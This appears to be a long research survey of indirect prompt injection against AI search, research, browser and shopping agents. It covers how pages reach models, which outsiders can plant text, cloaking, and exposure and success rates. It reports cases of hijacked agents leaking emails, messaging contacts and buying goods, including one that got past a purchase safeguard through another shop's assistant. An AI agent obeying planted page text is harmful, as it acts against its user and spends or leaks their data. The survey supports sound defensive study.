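# Attacker-owned websites and third-party-writable web content as sources of prompt injection

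## How AI agents read web pages and how a page can instruct them

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker puts text where the software will later read it, such as on a web page, rather than typing it into the software directly. The attacker words the text so that the model follows it instead of the user's request. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to a page for any AI reading it to recommend a certain shop. If the model follows the instruction, a user who asks for a summary of the page gets one that recommends the shop.

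The attack works because an LLM receives all its input as one continuous sequence, called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text of any page the system has fetched, and a record of the steps so far. A developer can label the fetched text as untrusted and train the model to respect the label, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to the lack of a reliable mechanism for separating instructions from data. In six of their test runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it.

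Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection, in which anyone who can write text that a system is likely to retrieve can remotely attack other people's sessions. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, and on small applications of their own. In the Bing tests, they put instructions in a web page's source code, where a human visitor would not see them, and let the chatbot's browser sidebar read the page. The instructions steered the model, in most cases for the rest of the conversation, and got past filters that stopped similar text in the chat box.

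These demonstrations targeted 2023 systems and did not include success rates. Newer models reject many crude attempts, but the problem has not been solved. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, OpenAI said in late 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to go away completely, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning.

### Kinds of agent and the harm each can do

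An AI search engine runs a query, takes the snippets or fetched text of a few pages, and writes an answer with links. It cannot click or buy, so an attacker can only affect the user through the answer. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce wrong summaries, politically slanted replies and phishing links. They also showed how such a system can leak data. They told the model only to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. After a question about the weather, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and then their work, and finally urged them to open a link that could send the name to the attacker.

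A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. The possible harms are much the same, but it reads far more pages written by strangers, and what it reads early on affects what it searches for next. Bing Chat sometimes ran follow-up searches for evidence to support a planted claim. In a research agent, the same behaviour could bias the whole investigation, and a reader given forty citations will seldom open the one that leads to the page with the planted claim.

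A browser agent operates a browser on the user's behalf. It observes the page, decides on a step, clicks or types, and then observes the result to decide on the next step. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this cycle a sense-plan-act loop. The user is often logged in to email, bank and social media accounts while the agent works. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) warns that an attacker who gains control of the agent can reach whatever the user's browser can reach.

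Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection both from a comment on a site they did not own and from a page they controlled. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, tested Perplexity's Comet with a comment on a Reddit post. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* recounts that the user asked only for a summary, but the comment made the agent look up the user's email address, trigger a one-time login code and open Gmail. The security firm Zenity used its own page to test OpenAI's Atlas browser. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, from August 2026, describes how Atlas, asked to sign up for a newsletter, followed hidden text on the sign-up page and messaged every contact in the user's WhatsApp account, inviting them to sign up too.

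A shopping agent is a search or browser agent that chooses goods and sometimes pays for them. The mildest harm is that the agent picks a worse or more expensive product than the user would have, and the user may never notice. Money can also leave the user's account. Zenity's researchers got Atlas to add a shipping address and put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete it, and Rufus did. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas.

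These kinds overlap. The same product may answer one request from snippets and fill in a payment form for another.

### Page representations

An agent's software first converts a web page into a form the model can process, and this page representation determines which planted text reaches the model. The table lists the common forms. Markup means the tags that structure a page, metadata means descriptions of the page meant for machines, and an embedded frame is a window in the page that shows another page, often an advertisement from another site.

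| Form | What the model gets | Markup | Comments in the code, metadata | Text outside the visible area | Embedded frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippet | A title, an address, a line or two of text | No | At most the page's description of itself | Only if the search engine picks it | No |
| Extracted text | The words, without the tags | No | Usually no | Yes | Usually no |
| HTML | The page's source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | The frame's address, seldom its content |
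| Accessibility tree | An outline of headings, text, links, buttons and fields | Roles and labels only | No | Mostly yes | Depends on the tool |
| Screenshot | A picture of the screen | No | No | Only after scrolling | Yes, as drawn |

A search snippet gives an attacker little room, and the search engine ultimately determines which lines appear in it. Extracted text gives the attacker more room and removes formatting that could warn the model that a sentence was hidden. For example, visitors can't see white text on a white background, but the model receives it in the same form as the rest of the page's text.

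Khodayari and colleagues measured how the form in which a model receives a page affects how often it follows planted instructions. They took 100 prompts that they had found planted on real pages, gave the pages to 13 models in four forms, and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response, which includes the technical headers that precede a page. Small models reading extracted text followed it in 8% of runs. The researchers attribute the lower rates to structure, which they say lets a model notice that somebody hid the passage.

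The snapshot figure fits that explanation reasonably well. The HTML and raw-response figures are harder to interpret because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones produced no usable output. Long pages exceeded some models' context windows, which most affected the small models, the ones that also followed injected instructions most often. The rates also depend on both whether the text survived the conversion and whether the model then complied. Nearly all the prompts in the collection were blunt orders to drop the current task, and a determined attacker would write better ones.

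HTML keeps everything on a page, including comments, the metadata that supplies link previews, and JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable facts such as price and rating that sites publish for search engines. People have planted instructions in all three. Every tag adds to the tokens a model must process, so for years developers favored leaner formats, but that may be changing. *Read More, Think More*, a 2026 comparison of page representations, found that stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker models often did worse with HTML. If developers respond by using full HTML, more text that visitors don't see will reach the model.

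Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines it as the part of the page's full element tree that matters for presenting content. The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a parcel's weight takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. The tree's quality depends on how well the site labels its elements. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that pages drawn on a canvas, as one picture, or built from tags that carry no meaning give weaker cues. Labels can also hide instructions to an agent, because sighted visitors never see many of them.

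A screenshot shows only what a visitor could see at that moment. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that an agent reading the element tree already has in its input. The same is true of planted text further down the page. Many agents combine forms of input, but adding screenshots does not seem to make them much safer. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site, where attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with screenshots added, a difference well within chance.

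Commercial products differ in which parts of a page they read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026, including Atlas in two modes, for a total of eight configurations. All eight read text that the user had scrolled out of view. Four read embedded frames: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Three read elements that the page had hidden: Atlas in both modes and Claude for Chrome. Firefox gave its model the least, since its summary button sent the text of the main page without indicating that a frame existed. A sentence planted in a page can therefore reach one agent but not another.

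### Origins, scripts and sanitising

Browsers have had to cope with hostile pages for decades, and a few of their basic ideas recur throughout the work on agents.

An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages on the same host normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page do not.

The same-origin policy is a browser rule that prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's script cannot read the account balance. The policy does not restrict the user, who can still copy an account number from one tab to the other.

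Cross-site scripting gets around the same-origin policy by putting the attacker's script on the victim site's page, for instance through a comment box that publishes whatever visitors type. The next visitor's browser runs the script as the site's own code, so it can read the same data the site can.

Websites usually stop visitors from planting malicious code by sanitising what they submit before publishing it. The sanitiser removes or disarms anything a browser would run as code, which it can recognise by its grammar. It can't recognise an instruction to an LLM this way, because the instruction is written in ordinary language, like the legitimate comments the site is meant to publish.

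The same-origin policy works little better, because agents cross origins as part of their normal work. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, give the example of a user who asks for an email summarising an article in another tab, which requires the agent to read one site and write to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, argue that data can cross origins through the agent's history. Payment details that the agent handled on one page remain in its context when it opens the next, where an attacker can plant text telling the agent to reveal them. In their account, the injected text plays the role of a script. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across origins in Atlas's Agent Mode, both from a frame to the page containing it and from the page to the frame. They found the preconditions for the attack in three other products, though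 their simple injections failed there.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. That would limit the damage from a successful injection, but it would not identify who wrote each sentence on a page. A stranger's review on a shop's page has the same origin as the shop's own returns policy.

### One request, from search to answer

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to "find a good pair of headphones under $100". At first, the agent's context contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. The agent then turns the request into a search query, and from then on, text written by third parties enters the context at several points.

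1. The search results bring titles and snippets. The owners of the listed pages supplied most of these words, and advertisers wrote the sponsored entries. An AI search engine may stop at this point and answer.
2. The agent opens a guide to budget headphones. The guide may belong to a magazine, or an attacker may have put it up last week. In the second case the attacker controls everything the server sends, down to the comments in the code.
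3. It opens a forum thread to see what owners of the headphones think. Anyone with an account could have written the replies.
4. It opens a shop's listing. The seller wrote the title and the description, and customers wrote the reviews, all of it on a page that belongs to the shop.
5. Any of these pages may carry advertisements in embedded frames. Their text enters if the agent takes screenshots or reads frames, and otherwise stays out.
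6. If the user has asked the agent to buy, it may also deal with the shop's own assistant, whose replies can draw on the same listing and the same reviews.

The agent then compares what it has found and names a pair. By that time the context may hold eight words from the user and many thousands from strangers. A sentence from the forum thread can still be in the context when the agent reaches the checkout page, where the user's card is on file.

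## Who can write on a web page: owners, contributors, sellers and advertisers

The strangers whose words reached the headphones agent had very unequal control over what it read. An attacker who owns a page controls the whole response, including the text, code, metadata and headers. Third-party-writable content is text or images that someone other than the site's operator can place on the operator's pages. An attacker needs a server, or control of somebody else's, to serve an attacker-owned page, but can add third-party content with just an account, a seller's agreement or an advertising budget.

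### Classes of outside writer

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, a defence for web agents, sort the content of an honest site by its origin. Developer content is the operator's own, such as menus, buttons and account settings. The other three classes are all third-party-writable:

- User content comes from ordinary users and includes comments, forum posts and reviews.
- Hosted-party content comes from a business or contributor that the platform hosts, such as a marketplace seller who writes a listing.
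- External content comes from outside the site and appears embedded in its pages, such as advertisements and social media posts.

One product page on a marketplace can hold all four classes under a single web address.

External content is the hardest kind to distinguish from the site's own. A frame has its own origin, so the browser can identify its source, but many outside companies instead supply a script that writes text directly into the host page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, traced which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages. Browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. Site operators often don't know every third party on their pages, because third parties load others. Iqbal cites a count in which the median site among the top thousand included 66 third parties. Few of these companies are likely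 to be hostile, but a page's address doesn't reliably show who wrote its text.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into two types, the website's owner and a malicious user. A marketplace seller counts as a user, as does someone who comments on Reddit. This division shows whether the attacker can rewrite the whole page, but it has no obvious place for advertisers. One attack in the paper's survey uses pop-ups, emails and messages. A summary table attributes it to a malicious user, while the text attributes it to the website owner. Both labels are defensible, since anyone can send an email but not everyone can put a pop-up on a page. In *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, the attacker buys the pop-up as advertising space, which fits neither label.

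*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three positions for the attacker: running a whole website, posting on a trusted site as a user, and controlling a third-party frame. These are close to Villa and colleagues' classes with the attacker-owned page added, though *SPIDES* has no separate category for sellers.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categories with a rule that content is untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it. A shop's official product descriptions are trusted under this rule, but reviews are not, and neither are listings the shop has gathered from other companies, even though no outsider posted those listings. The rule therefore covers text that the operator imports from others, which a list of who can write on the page can miss. It is harder to apply from outside, because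 two listings that look the same may differ only in who supplied the text, and often only the operator knows who did.

Most of this work leaves out attacker-owned pages. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest owner, partly because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that owners have little reason to attack their own users and would damage their reputation if they did. Iqbal also considers only honest sites, as do Villa and colleagues. The assumption is sensible for the site of a bank or a large shop, but not for a newly registered domain set up to attack agents.

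Nikolić and colleagues also argue that a malicious site is unsafe to visit whatever the defence, because it can do harm as soon as it loads. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, by contrast, hold that people can safely visit untrusted sites in a modern browser, because the browser keeps a hostile page away from the user's device and from other sites. In their view, much of the danger in a hostile page is new and comes from the agent.

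### What each writer controls

Platforms set their own rules, so the table gives the usual case. Its last column covers external content that sits in a frame.

| Power | Attacker-owned page | User content | Hosted-party content | External content in a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, metadata, scripts | All | None, though a thread's title may become the page's title | Only fields that the platform copies into titles and structured data | Its own, inside the frame |
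| Hiding text | Any method | What the formatting tools allow, such as collapsed text | Long descriptions, image descriptions | Labels for screen readers, and other methods inside the frame |
| Cloaking (different pages for agents and humans) | Yes | No | No | Partly, since advertising systems already choose what each visitor gets |
| Multi-page flows, fake login forms | Yes | Only by linking to another site | Only by linking, where the platform allows it | A form in the frame, or the page behind the advertisement |
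| Length | As much as the agent will read | The platform's limit on a post | The platform's limit on each field | Little visible text, more in the code |
| Moderation | None on the page itself, though hosts, search engines and browser blocklists may act | Filters, moderators, votes, reports | Seller checks, listing rules | The advertising network's review |
| Cost and lifetime | A domain and hosting, often cheap; lasts until someone takes it down | Usually a free account; lasts until deletion, or until newer posts bury it | A seller's account and sometimes fees; lasts while the listing is live | Payment by view or click; lasts as long as the budget |

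Websites restrict what users can post to protect against malicious code. Zverev and colleagues let their malicious user post text and images but not HTML, reasoning that a site that published users' HTML would have a conventional security vulnerability. Advertisers can usually do more. In *DoomArena*, the attacker buys a banner and hides instructions in its accessibility labels.

An outside company has much more power over a page if its script runs directly in the page rather than in a frame. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) studies WebMCP, a standard that lets a page register functions for an agent to call. Advertising and analytics scripts that run directly in the page share an origin with the site's own code, so they can use the same interface. An attacker who took over such a script would have powers close to those of the site's owner.

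Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious user uploads a subtly altered product photo, causing the software that captions images for the agent to produce a caption containing the attacker's instruction. In another attack, a site's owner alters the pixels of the whole page to steer an agent that works from screenshots. This attack requires access to the internals of the agent's model. *Harness Matters* (2026) plays down pixel-level attacks in general because attackers must tailor them to particular models.

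### What full control adds

Cloaking means serving different pages to different visitors from the same web address. A web server receives each visitor's IP address and a header that usually identifies the visiting software, and scripts on the page can record how the visitor behaves. An attacker who runs the server can therefore send planted instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents, and send everyone else an ordinary article. Search engines have long penalised an older version, in which spammers show the search engine's crawler one page and readers another.

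An attacker who owns a site can send different pages to different visitors, which mainly helps the attacker avoid detection. A user who follows up a suspicious citation finds a harmless page, and so may a security company that scans the site. A commenter cannot do this, because the platform decides what to send to whom.

Cloaking should work better against some agents than others. A search company's page-fetching software often identifies itself. A browser agent running in the user's browser sends much the same requests as the user does, so the server has less information to tell them apart. An AI search engine that answers from a stored index reads whatever the crawler received, perhaps weeks earlier. Villa and colleagues also consider an attacker who infers the agent's task through web tracking and adapts the injection to it.

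An attacker who controls a whole site can also build a false setting around the user's task. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three tests of AI browsers, which used a fake Walmart shop, a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo, and a fake CAPTCHA that hid instructions to the agent. Iqbal reports that when researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details without asking and completed the purchase within seconds. A reviewer on the real Walmart site could at most have posted a link to such a shop.

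An attacker who controls a page's code can steal data or money even when the agent does exactly what the user asked. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a way for users to approve an agent's actions, describes a form that has hidden fields or sends its contents to another site. A script can also show a harmless recipient while the user approves a payment, then swap in the attacker's details when the payment is submitted.

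*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fall for false settings. It tested five open-source agent frameworks running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The test pages used five kinds of persuasion: forged identities, urgency, claims that most other users had agreed, rewards, and extra steps added to the task. Each page was designed to make the agent grant excessive permissions, download something malicious, disclose personal details, or disclose sensitive details such as card numbers. Attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% with forged identities.

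Those figures are weak evidence about current products, which run on newer models and add their own safeguards. But the weakness persists in models newer than GPT-4o. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* reports that social engineering remained highly effective at extracting personal data from frontier agents across 91 attacker-controlled sites. Wu and colleagues note that the same deceptive material could also reach a harmless page owned by someone else through a compromised widget or an advertisement.

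### Cross-site prompting

Villa and colleagues call indirect prompt injection "cross-site prompting" when an attacker places it on a legitimate site. In their example, Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop. Eve, who doesn't own the shop, has posted a review instructing the agent to reply to it with Alice's credit card details. Eve doesn't need a server to receive the details, because the shop's reply feature publishes them.

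The name is a deliberate reference to cross-site scripting. In both attacks, an outsider uses a legitimate site's publishing features to reach later visitors, then acts with their authority.

An attacker-owned page falls outside the definition. The most similar older attack is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Trail of Bits compares its attacks on agentic browsers to both. Request forgery itself also still works against agents. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* lists a request-forgery flaw in OpenAI's Atlas, called Tainted Memories, which let attackers write lasting instructions into the assistant's memory.

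Prompt injection differs from cross-site scripting in several ways. A site that publishes a stranger's script has made a mistake that its programmers can fix, whereas Eve's shop was meant to publish the review. The browser can isolate an advertisement in a frame from the rest of the page, but Villa and colleagues point out that nothing isolates the advertisement's text once it is in the agent's context.

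Prompt injection can also do damage beyond the site where it appears. An injected script normally gets only the powers of the site that published it, but *Agentic Browser Security*, from Brave, stresses that the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet reached other sites too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that once an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

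Browsers also rely on the user being human. Iqbal gives the examples that a page may open a pop-up only after the user has clicked something, and that a site must get permission before using the camera. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can do the clicking itself.

Cross-site scripting is more dangerous than prompt injection in one respect, because a browser runs an injected script every time, while a model may ignore an injected instruction. The blunt prompts that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real pages seldom worked. An attacker who puts a prompt in a comment therefore needs models to read it many times or needs to write it well, and preferably both.

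### Hard cases

How much of a storefront a seller controls depends on where it is hosted. On a large marketplace, the storefront is hosted-party content, since the marketplace designs the page and the seller fills in the fields. If the seller rents a shop on their own domain from a shop-building service, they may control the text, the layout and some of the scripts. The service still sets the headers, so the page doesn't meet the strict definition of attacker-owned, but it would look much the same to an agent as one that does.

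Blog authors' powers on shared platforms vary in the same way. Authors have roughly the powers of a seller if the platform's templates are fixed. If they can edit the template and add scripts, they have most of an owner's powers, including the ability to add a fake login form.

A README is the introductory document that a code-hosting site displays on a software project's front page. It is hosted-party content, because the project's owner supplies the page's main content and the host supplies everything around it. Bug reports and comments from visitors are user content. A coding agent has good reason to follow the README's installation steps, but much less reason to obey a comment.

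Wikipedia articles are user content, but they are harder to recognize as such than comments are. A comment appears in a box with a name beside it, whereas an edit to an article is mixed in with other people's text and its author is shown only in the page history. Nikolić and colleagues list reading articles among the tasks that need no untrusted content. That is true of a newspaper's own articles, but on a wiki their rule would make the whole article untrusted, because the site's operator vouches for none of it. Other editors can undo a bad edit within minutes on a busy page, but an agent that reads the page before then gets the attacker's version.

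Liu and colleagues treat a hacked website as attacker-owned, which is correct when the intruder controls the server. But someone who has stolen one journalist's password may only be able to edit articles, with no access to headers or scripts. A full break-in gives the attacker the powers listed in the table's first column, along with the reputation the real owner spent years building. The honest-owner assumption then fails even if the real owner is honest. The attacker's main drawback is limited time, since the owner will eventually notice.

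When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the name, and an attacker who does so owns every page on the new site. Old links still lead to the domain, and old lists of trusted sites may still include it. Zverev and colleagues suggest that users could start their list of trusted origins from public reputation databases, and Nikolić and colleagues suggest allow-lists of trusted domains. Both kinds of list identify sites by domain name, so someone has to remove a name when it has a new owner.

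One known attack fits none of these classes. According to Wiz, the security firm Cato Networks disclosed a technique called HashJack, which puts the instruction after the # sign in a web address. The attacker writes only the link, which can point to a reputable site that the attacker neither owns nor has written on.

### Instructions and lies

Piet and colleagues discuss a user who asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. They count a review of a $2,000 pair as prompt injection if it instructs the model to ignore the budget. They don't count fake praise for the second-best pair in the price range, because it could also trick a human. Subtler harms do count if the attacker causes them by instructing the model, for example when a seller gets the agent to buy a copy of a watch from a less reputable brand.

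Villa and colleagues also exclude fake reviews, calling them a moderation problem older than web agents, but they use a different test. They ask whether the attack needs permissions that the user's task does not. If the task is to buy a bow tie, an attack that resets a password needs extra permissions, but one that makes the agent choose the wrong bow tie doesn't. A review that orders any AI reader to recommend the product is therefore injection by Piet and colleagues' test but outside what Prismata is designed to prevent.

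Other papers define the boundary of prompt injection differently. Wu and colleagues present social engineering of agents as a separate threat that needs no prompt injection. *Harness Matters* lists prompt injection and deceptive web design as the two main practical risks from websites. Liu and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some planted text that contains no explicit instruction.

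The groups disagree mostly because they have different aims. Many defences work by stopping an agent from treating data as instructions, which doesn't help when the data is false. An agent that fixes all its steps in advance will still buy the product with the best forged reviews. People who build such defences can reasonably leave false data out of scope, but people who measure harm have equally good reason to include it, since the user loses the same money whether the agent was injected or deceived. Their figures therefore measure different things. The 67.5% in Wu and colleagues' tests is a rate of successful deception and isn't comparable with injection rates.

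Asking whether a human would be fooled doesn't always settle the question either, because the same page can fool an agent but not a person, or the reverse. David Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that attacks on agents are to some extent "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines". But a person might spot a misspelled domain in the address bar, while an agent working from extracted text may never receive the address.

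A more useful test for telling injection from deception is whether the agent is still working on the user's task. An injection replaces the user's request with the attacker's, whereas a deceived agent keeps the user's goal but is misled about how to reach it. Wiz describes an attack on OpenAI's Operator agent in which solving a fake CAPTCHA triggered a file download. A Google researcher disclosed it under the name Task Injection, but by this test it was a deception, because the agent treated the CAPTCHA as a necessary step in the user's task. *The Verifiable Action Card* would class it as injection, since its definition includes page text that presents a malicious step as a required part of the task.

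## Reachability: the chance that an agent reads planted text

An injected instruction and a plausible lie both fail if the agent never reads them. Exposure happens when planted text enters the model's context during a task. Reachability is the probability of exposure for a given agent, task and placement. Conditional success is the probability that the attacker gets what they wanted once the model has read the text.

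Reachability varies widely between systems. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI search systems on the same queries. Perplexity's Sonar retrieved an average of 14 pages per query, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, retrieved 9. GPT-4o, when searching was optional, averaged fewer than one. If an agent answers from memory, it has no chance of reading text planted on the web during that task.

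### Separating exposure from success

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated an attacker who adds a short recommendation for a made-up product or service to a page that deep-research agents read. For each run they recorded whether the agent received the planted text (E, for exposure) and whether its report mentioned the product (M, for mention). In general, the probability of a mention has two parts:

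Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E] + Pr[not E] × Pr[M | not E]

They saw no mentions without exposure, so the second part is zero and the formula becomes:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

In one test, agents were exposed to the planted text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the product in 50.6% of those, so 30.7% of all reports contained a mention. Unexposed agents added no mentions because the products were fictional and agents had nowhere else to learn about them. Agents would recommend a real product in some reports even without the planted text, so a researcher would have to compare the results with reports from unpoisoned runs.

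When an attack's overall success rate falls, the rate alone doesn't show whether the agent read the planted text less often or resisted it more often. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted instructions in the output of a tool the agent was expected to call, and varied how late in the task that tool came. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the text was in the first tool's output, but in only 4 of 20 when it was in the second's. The rate fell mainly because the agent finished the task before reaching the text in 13 of the second set of runs. Among the runs that did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 and 4 of 7, and these samples are too small to show whether those rates really differ.

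Planted text can also reach a model without hijacking it. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built pages to match queries about scientific claims and got them into the top ten results in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method. They then ran 104 cases through two small models and confirmed no hijacks. They settled the criterion for a hijack after looking at preliminary labels, so this is weak evidence that the models were safe. Their filter cut exposure by about 83%, but with no confirmed hijacks, the test can't show that the filter prevented any.

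*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested agent software over 14,560 runs. Under one of two scoring methods, 5.6% of runs were full successes. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model, but the run met neither the full nor the partial criterion for success.

### The recurrence score

Attackers can't know exactly what a user will ask, and a deep-research agent turns each question into searches that change from run to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore score a page by how often an agent retrieves it across a set of related questions:

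recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ questions in the set

A forum thread that an agent retrieves for 8 of 11 versions of a question has a recurrence of 0.73. An attacker can estimate its recurrence by running related searches and noting which pages keep appearing.

For text planted on a single page, recurrence is an upper limit on average reachability over those questions, because the agent may retrieve the page without receiving the sentence the attacker added. Recurrence doesn't measure a page's rank or credibility, or whether the agent uses the page after retrieving it.

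### The steps to exposure

For an agent to reach an attacker-owned page through search, a search engine must index the page, the page must rank high enough for the agent to see it, and the agent must open it. The attacker decides where the planted text goes, so it will usually be in the part of the page that the agent reads. If the agent reads only the search results, the text must appear in the snippet instead.

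Attackers have a small advantage over reputable publishers in indexing. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews were less likely to retrieve sites that blocked Google's AI crawler. Reputable publishers often block such crawlers, but an attacker who wants agents to read a page has no reason to.

Contributed text usually appears on a page that a search engine has already indexed and ranked. For the text to reach an agent, the agent must open that page, and the text must have survived moderation and be in the part the agent reads. An agent that answers from a stored index may miss a comment posted after the page was indexed.

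Planted text may not reach an agent even when a search returns the page that contains it. Reddit blocks simple page requests, so the three open-source agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests normally received only search snippets of about 25 words from it. A real comment would reach those agents only if it appeared in the snippet. Agents that get a full thread may still discard most of it. One of the three, Co-STORM, cut the combined text of its sources to 1,000 words per turn, and another, OmniThink, kept only the three passages most similar to each section of its report.

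Zhang and colleagues used software to append the planted text to whatever the search service returned for the chosen page, rather than posting it on the live web. Their snippet tests therefore measured how often agents retrieved the host page. Agents would see a real comment less often, because moderators might remove it or the snippet might not include it.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an attacker wants a shopping agent to recommend a certain pair of headphones. They can publish a review site with a long, carefully written text, or post a short comment in a popular forum thread. The numbers in this example are invented, and each percentage is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded.

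| | Attacker's review site | Comment in a popular thread |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Search engine indexes the site: 80% | Agent opens the thread: 50% |
| Second step | Site ranks where the agent sees it: 5% | Comment survives moderation: 40% |
| Third step | Agent opens the site: 50% | Comment falls in the part the agent reads: 50% |
| Reachability | 2% | 10% |
| Conditional success | 60% | 20% |
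| Overall success | 1.2% | 2% |

Over 1,000 runs, the text on the review site succeeds 12 times and the comment succeeds 20 times, even though an agent that reads the site's text is three times as likely to follow it.

Now suppose the user asks about a brand that few pages discuss. The site's chance of ranking where the agent sees it rises from 5% to 25%, and everything else stays the same. Its reachability becomes 10% and its overall success rate becomes 6%, or 60 runs in 1,000, which is three times the comment's rate.

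An attacker could also publish many sites. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of reading each of 50 sites, it would have a 64% chance of reading at least one. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the sites would compete for the same few search results, and a search engine that flagged one as spam might remove the rest.

### Retrieval from a document collection

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, argue that most tests of indirect prompt injection skip the hardest step by placing the malicious text directly in the model's context. They studied systems that search a collection using embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system retrieves the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

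They used 11 standard collections, ranging in size from tens of thousands to 8.8 million documents, and took 100 queries from each. For each query, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. A plain injected instruction never reached the top five. This makes sense, because an order to ignore all other sources has little in common with a question about a clinical trial, for example.

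Their attack therefore splits the planted text into a trigger fragment, which makes the document look relevant to the query, and an attack fragment, which carries the instruction. They found trigger fragments with an automated search that only needed to query the embedding model, at a cost of $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's model. Fragments of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) put the document in the top five results for 95.6% of queries on average, compared with 29.5% for fragments of three tokens. The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the query.

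They also report near-perfect retrieval on all eight embedding models they tried, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. That comparison used only one collection, of financial questions. The attacker needs a good idea of which model the target uses, since fragments built for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's.

The finding that unoptimised text isn't retrieved applies to bare instructions. In another test, Chang and colleagues planted on-topic false statements without a trigger fragment, and the system retrieved them for 46% to 100% of queries, depending on the collection. Such statements may not need a trigger because they are already relevant to the user's question.

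Agents that retrieved planted text didn't always act on it. In tests on an email archive, the malicious email ranked in the top five results every time, but a single GPT-4o agent executed the attacker's code in only 2% to 4% of runs. The rate was 72% to 80% when a team of GPT-4o agents divided up the work and the attacker adapted the text to them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate, and never saw the email itself.

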